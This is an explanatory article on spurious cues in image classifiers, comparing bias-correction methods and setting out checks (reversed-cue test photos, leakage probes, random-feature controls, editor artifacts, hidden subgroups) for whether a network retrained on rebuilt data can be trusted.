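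The comparison probably favours CFKD. Both authors had worked on the method, and its scores on five of the datasets are identical to those Bender and colleagues had already published. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, which the other methods didn't have. DFR had to use images the network had already trained on, usually 32 in total. The network already classified most of these sets perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it also started from one that had already memorised most of the training data.

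Delzer and Bender then replaced the correct group labels with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heat maps. This worked well only for the squares. On the blond hair datasets, SpRAy grouped photos by background colour instead of gender, and the researchers couldn't get usable labels. On one of the smiling datasets, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on that dataset fell from 68.7% to 57.0%.

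### Too few examples to choose a model

Even with correct labels, it was hard to tell which version of a model was best. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image shifts the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A classifier with a true accuracy of 50% on two such groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation images right. Someone who tried 100 equally poor settings could expect about six to do so, if the outcomes were independent.

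Delzer and Bender found such errors. On one of the blond hair datasets, P-ClArC worked best on the validation images when applied after the first layer, but best on the test images when applied after the sixth. On the follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, but calculating the cue's direction differently would have given 81.1%. Methods with many settings were affected most, because each additional setting is another chance for a poor model to look good. CFKD avoided the problem by using the teacher's judgements to choose a model.

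It may be better to reserve more of the rare examples for validation instead of training on nearly all of them. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 80%, an estimate from two images has a standard error of 28 points, while an estimate from 64 images has a standard error of 5. When there are too few rare examples to do this, a method with few settings to tune is safer than one that needs a long search.

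### Choosing between correction and rebuilding

When the cue is known and every group has at least a few dozen examples, DFR is a reasonable first attempt because it takes little compute. Group DRO is the next step if retraining the last layer isn't enough. Rebuilding the dataset is more attractive when a group is empty, when an expert has to approve the changes, or when other people will train their own networks on the data.

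| Method | Labels for the cue | Retraining | What a person can inspect | If the cue is unknown | If cue and core feature always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | For all training examples | Whole network | Accuracy and weight of each group | Can't define the groups | Fails, because some groups are empty |
| Training twice | None | Two networks | Examples with extra weight | Can work if the first network's errors reveal the cue | Fails, because no errors reveal the cue |
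| DFR | For a small balanced set | Last layer | Weights of the last layer | Can't balance the set | Needs balanced examples from elsewhere and a network that has learned the core feature |
| Data pruning | None | Whole network | Removed examples | Designed for this case | The cue still predicts every remaining label |
| SITAR | None | Autoencoder and classifier | Images decoded as one number changes | Can work if the cue correlates most strongly with the label | Can work, but did poorly on Waterbirds |
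| Rebuilding the data | None to many, depending on the design | Usually an editor and a new network | Edited images or texts, but not embeddings | Can work if the design's assumption fits the cue | Can work if a person, a teacher or the design's assumption separates the two |

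## Testing whether the result can now be trusted

Suppose someone has rebuilt the 10,000 photos of cooks and mechanics without the uniform's colour and trained a new network on them. The new network scores 90% on new photos from the same source, where the old one scored 95%. Accuracy should drop when colour is removed, but it could also drop if the editor left some colour behind and blurred the work shown in the photos. Six checks help to distinguish these cases, assuming someone confirmed before the rebuilding that the original network relied on colour.

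### Real photos with the cue reversed

The first check is the network's accuracy on real, unedited photos in which the cue is absent or points to the wrong label. The team has to set these photos aside before it rebuilds anything.

Test photos without the cue show whether a network has learned the core feature, but only photos with the cue reversed show whether it still follows the cue. The best predictor for the original photos gives the work a weight of 2.20 and colour a weight of 2.94. If everyone wore grey, the prediction would depend only on the work, and this predictor would score 90%. On people in the less common uniform, it would score 0%, because colour outweighs the work.

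A good score on rebuilt photos proves little, because these photos have the same flaws that the editor introduced into the training photos. Networks trained on rebuilt photos of rough terrain did well on rebuilt photos but much worse on real ones. Xing and colleagues' chest X-ray classifiers improved far more on edited scans than on real scans.

Another problem is that real photos contain the cue at full strength. Suppose the editor only fades the colour, changing its value from 1 or −1 to 0.1 or −0.1, and the new network gives it a weight of 10. On rebuilt photos, colour then contributes 1 to the log-odds and the work contributes 2.20, so the work determines the network's answer, which is right 90% of the time even when the colour misleads. On real photos, colour contributes 10, and the network gets everyone in the less common uniform wrong. If the finished system will run every new photo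 through the editor, the test should too, but it should still start from real photos.

A test on another dataset is a poor substitute, since that dataset may contain the same cue, as the COVID-19 collections did. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares such tests with previously documented failures in question-answering models, and disputes the common assumption that the tests capture how a model might fail in use.

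If the data contain no exceptions to the cue, someone has to photograph cooks in blue. A hundred photos would be enough for a first look, since the standard error at an accuracy of 85% would be 3.6 percentage points. An estimate from only a handful would be as unreliable as those from the tiny validation sets described earlier.

### Recovering the cue from the rebuilt data

The second check measures leakage. It trains a second network, often called an attacker, to recover the removed cue from the rebuilt data.

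The attacker needs balanced data, because otherwise it could infer the colour from the work and be right for 86% of the photos. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) avoids this problem by training and testing the attacker on data in which the attribute and the label are unrelated. For the uniforms, this means using equal numbers of cooks and mechanics in each colour, so that guessing is right for 50% of the photos.

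Suppose the attacker recovers the colour with accuracy *r*, and its errors are equally common whether or not the colour matches the job. The recovered colour then points to the right job either when the attacker is right and the colour matches, or when the attacker is wrong and the colour doesn't match:

0.95*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*) = 0.05 + 0.9*r*

At *r* = 0.7, this is 68%, well below the 90% from the work. The leftover colour would be better evidence than the work only if *r* were above 0.944.

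This is reassuring but no guarantee. Hermann and colleagues showed in experiments that networks often favour a cue that is easier to extract over one that predicts better, and a faint tint may still be easier to extract than a person's activity.

A network may also use a cue that it doesn't need. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for linear classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between the classes. Ordinary training tends to produce such classifiers when the classes are fully separable. If the core feature and the cue are both 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the classes are 2 apart on the core feature alone and 2.83 apart on the two together. The classifier therefore uses both, although the core feature alone would give 100% accuracy.

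The attacker's average accuracy can also hide an uneven leak. If the editor removes the colour completely from 60% of the photos and misses it in the other 40%, the attacker gets all of the 40% right and half of the rest, so *r* is again 0.7. But the best predictor for these photos would follow colour wherever it was still visible. Among people in the less common uniform, it would be wrong for the whole 40% and right for 90% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 54%. It's worth also checking the attacker's accuracy on the photos where it is most confident.

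A low *r* may only mean that the attacker was weak. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while a built-in attacker tried to recover the author's race, which they inferred from dialect and location. The built-in attacker's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance. They then trained a new attacker of the same design on the finished encodings of the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the earlier training, it reached 59.7%. A built-in attacker's failure is therefore poor evidence that the cue is gone. A new attacker provides a better test, and several of different kinds provide a better one still.

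Looking at the images is not a substitute for testing, because they can contain information that people can barely see. CycleGAN, a program that learns to turn aerial photos into maps and back, must reconstruct each photo from its map. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) report in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that it learned to hide information about the photo in the map as a nearly imperceptible fine pattern.

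Continuing to edit until every attacker fails would be a mistake, though. Kumar and colleagues' proof also applies to the attacker, so an attacker may rely partly on core features when the cue is correlated with them. They tested a method that repeatedly deletes whatever such a classifier uses. The more strongly the unwanted attribute was correlated with the label, the more of the useful features the method removed, until the main classifier did no better than chance.

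### Rebuilding from random features

A network might improve after rebuilding for reasons unrelated to the choice of features. The editor may blur details that the network would otherwise memorise, or the extra training may help. To test for this, the team reruns the whole pipeline with the same number of features, chosen at random.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) includes a control of this kind, using a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% after training on the original images and 98.2% after training on images with the background and watermark randomised. Edits chosen at random from the same library gave 76.3%, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing the right edits. Some of that third may come from random edits that happened to change the background or watermark, since the library included both kinds of edit.

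The control is worth repeating because a single random run could look better than it should by luck. If 5 of 100 features carry colour and the team removes 5 at random, it has a 23% chance of removing at least one that carries colour.

The random change also has to be as drastic as the real one. Alavi edited suspected cues and compared the effect on the network's output with that of harmless edits, such as flipping the image. Alavi also tested 30 placebos, which were edits of the same type that changed nothing relevant, such as swapping one forest background for another. Ten of the placebos appeared to be shortcuts when compared with harmless edits, but none did when Alavi used placebos as the comparison instead.

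A second control is to rebuild the images without removing any features. If accuracy on ordinary photos then falls from 95% to 88%, the editor is destroying useful detail, and choosing different features to remove will not restore it.

### Traces and mistakes of the editor

The fourth check is whether the editing itself predicts the label. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that passing a photo through an encoder and decoder leaves a faint trace over the whole picture, even where nobody edited it. A model can learn to use this trace as a cue when only some images have it, as with the recoloured uniforms.

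Adding artificial images to fill the rare groups carries this risk because the real images stay as biased as before. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that no set of added images can avoid it if one background is more common in one class and another background is more common in another class.

One remedy is to train the network on a balanced set of artificial images first and on the real photos afterwards, so that it never sees the two kinds together. Researchers raised worst-group accuracy this way by up to 20% over earlier methods. Training on the real photos can teach the network the old bias again, so they combine the remedy with methods such as group DRO. Their proof doesn't cover a dataset in which every image has gone through the same editor.

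Even then, the editor may treat the classes differently. It might leave a smoother surface when it dims a white jacket than when it lightens a blue one. Shamir's test for face datasets can be adapted to look for such traces by cutting a patch of bare wall from each photo and training a network to predict the job from that patch. If the network does better on the rebuilt photos than on the originals, the editor has added a cue.

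Someone should also inspect a random sample of the edits for mistakes. In the watermarked version of Waterbirds, Alavi planted bad edits that replaced the bird with one of the other type but kept the old label. When only the background was randomised, making 5% of the training images bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 50 edits is not enough to rule out such a rate, because there would still be a 5% chance of that result if 5.8% of all edits were bad. Finding none in a sample of 300 would lower this upper limit from 5.8% to 1%.

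An edit can also fail by leaving the cue in place. When Alavi used an image generator instead of exact cutting and pasting, the generator rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had actually switched the background. On the standard Waterbirds dataset, worst-group accuracy was 80.0% with generated edits and 93.5% with exact ones.

### The next shortcut

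A network that can no longer use one cue may use another. After researchers corrected for the known confounders in knee X-rays, their networks used other patterns instead. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) names this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

They built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, so a city car usually appears in an alley next to something like a fire hydrant. The table shows how many points of accuracy each network lost, compared with its average on images in the training proportions, when one or both cues misled:

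| Training | Average accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the loss from the other. Worst-group accuracy would not have shown this, because the worst group was the one in which both cues were misleading, and accuracy in that group rose each time.

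The last row is Li and colleagues' own method. It trains a separate final layer on each type of edited image and uses another classifier to set each layer's weight. It doesn't need labels for the cues, but someone has to know what kinds of cue there are.

The evidence from natural photos is weaker. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then trained networks on restyled images to reduce reliance on texture, but the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, though, so the difference is three images.

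Alavi explains the effect with log-odds. Suppose most cooks wear a hat and most mechanics don't, so that headgear also matches the job in 95% of the photos, independently of colour and work. The best predictor's log-odds in favour of the right job are then:

| | With colour | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only headgear misleads | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 |
| Headgear and colour mislead | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.69 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 |

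Colour had been offsetting the misleading hat. Without it, the model misclassifies people in the usual uniform but the wrong headgear, whom it had previously classified correctly, while it becomes less wrong on the hardest photos. Alavi proves that in a linear model of this kind, removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The effect was modest on the watermarked Waterbirds, where randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images in which only the watermark was misleading.

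By the same arithmetic, changing a cue can alter the network's score without altering its answer, so a search for the next cue should measure the score. If work, colour and headgear all point to "cook", changing the uniform to blue lowers the log-odds from 8.09 to 2.20, but the answer stays the same. In an experiment with eight planted cues in photos of cats and dogs, Alavi found that a search for changed answers detected nothing in three of five runs, because the other cues kept the answer the same. Measuring the change in the network's score revealed all eight.

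Sometimes removing the next shortcut requires collecting new data. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, did this twice for a program that recognises attempts to break into a website by trying many passwords. They trained four types of model on traffic from a university campus and tested them on traffic between commercial cloud services. After each round, they approximated the models with a simple decision tree to see what the models relied on. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found and have a maximum of 1.

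| Data | Main cue | F1 on campus | F1 on the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | Time-to-live value | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Second collection | Initial window size | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Third collection | No obvious shortcut | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

The time-to-live value limits how many routers a packet may pass through. Nearly all the harmless traffic had the same value because of the campus network's layout. Beltiukov and colleagues used a more varied mix of machines for the second collection, and the models switched to using the window size, which reflects how much data the server is ready to receive. For the third collection, the researchers made the attack program open a new connection for every password and added more varied harmless traffic.

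As a control, they doubled the amount of data without changing how they collected it. After the first round, this gave scores of only 0.51–0.57 on the cloud traffic, so more of the same data did not help. The final scores are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers had used poor results on the cloud traffic to help decide what counted as a shortcut. They don't claim that the last models are free of shortcuts. When they switched to a different password-guessing program, the average score fell to about 0.85 until they retrained the models with examples from that program.

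### Below the average

The last check is for groups that nobody has defined. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging can produce the common finding that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data. Some researchers have concluded from this finding that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

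Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data.
2. Record each model's accuracy on familiar test data, and which of the new examples it gets right.
3. Search for a subset of the new examples, of a chosen size, on which the models that did best on familiar data tend to do worst.
4. Check the result with models that played no part in the search.

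For chest X-rays, the new data were 71,433 scans from a hospital system that had supplied no training images. The correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on new data was 0.86 across all the new scans, but −0.60 on a subset of about 55,000. The models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest.

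In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, sums up the finding by saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. These percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, from 6% for a set of drawings to 75% for the X-rays. A correlation of −0.3 is weak, so the model ranked first on average may not rank last on the subset.

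Two results suggest that the reversal did not arise by chance from searching so many subsets. First, it also appeared in models that the search had not used, though it was weaker in those with a different type of architecture. Second, when Salaudeen and colleagues picked the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, so the subsets are not just the hardest cases. The method doesn't show which cue is responsible, and language models described the subsets inconsistently.

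Few teams can train up to 4,200 models, as this study did for one dataset. A team can instead check whether the ranking of the few models it has already trained reverses within any recorded subgroup, such as one hospital, camera or age range.

### What to report

A paper that presents a model trained on rebuilt data should give:

- the accuracy of every group on untouched real examples, before and after rebuilding, with the number of examples in each
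- how well fresh attackers recovered the cue from balanced data, and what kinds of network they were
- the results of rebuilding with random features and with all features
- how many edits a person inspected, how many had changed the core feature and how many had left the cue in place
- whether traces of the editor predict the label
- which other cues the team looked for, including any it didn't find
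- results for recorded subgroups, and any in which the ranking of models reverses
- who chose the features to keep, and which test results influenced decisions along the way.

For the cooks and mechanics, suppose the team set aside 100 real photos from each of the four groups and got these results:

| Check | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos, usual colour | Cooks 90%, mechanics 91% | As good as the work allows |
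| Real photos, misleading colour | Cooks 86%, mechanics 85%; both 0% before rebuilding | Large improvement |
| Recovery of colour | 60% on average, 66% where the attacker is most confident | Some leakage; the average corresponds to 59% accuracy for the job |
| Five random selections of features | 0–4% on the worst group | The choice of features made the difference |
| Job predicted from patches of wall | 51% on rebuilt photos, 50% on originals | No sign of a new cue |
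| 300 edits inspected | 2 changed the work | Probably no more than 2.1% bad |
| Headgear, background and brightness changed | Score moves no more than with placebos | No second shortcut among these three |
| Photos taken at night | 74% of 80, compared with 92% of the other 320 | Weak subgroup |

The network is still about 5 points less accurate when the colour misleads. With 200 photos in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so the gap could be due to chance or to the remaining colour. The team could reasonably use the network on daytime photos from the company that hands out uniforms at random. Before using it for the night shift, the team would need more photos to find out whether the work is just harder to see in the dark or the network is relying on something visible only in daylight.
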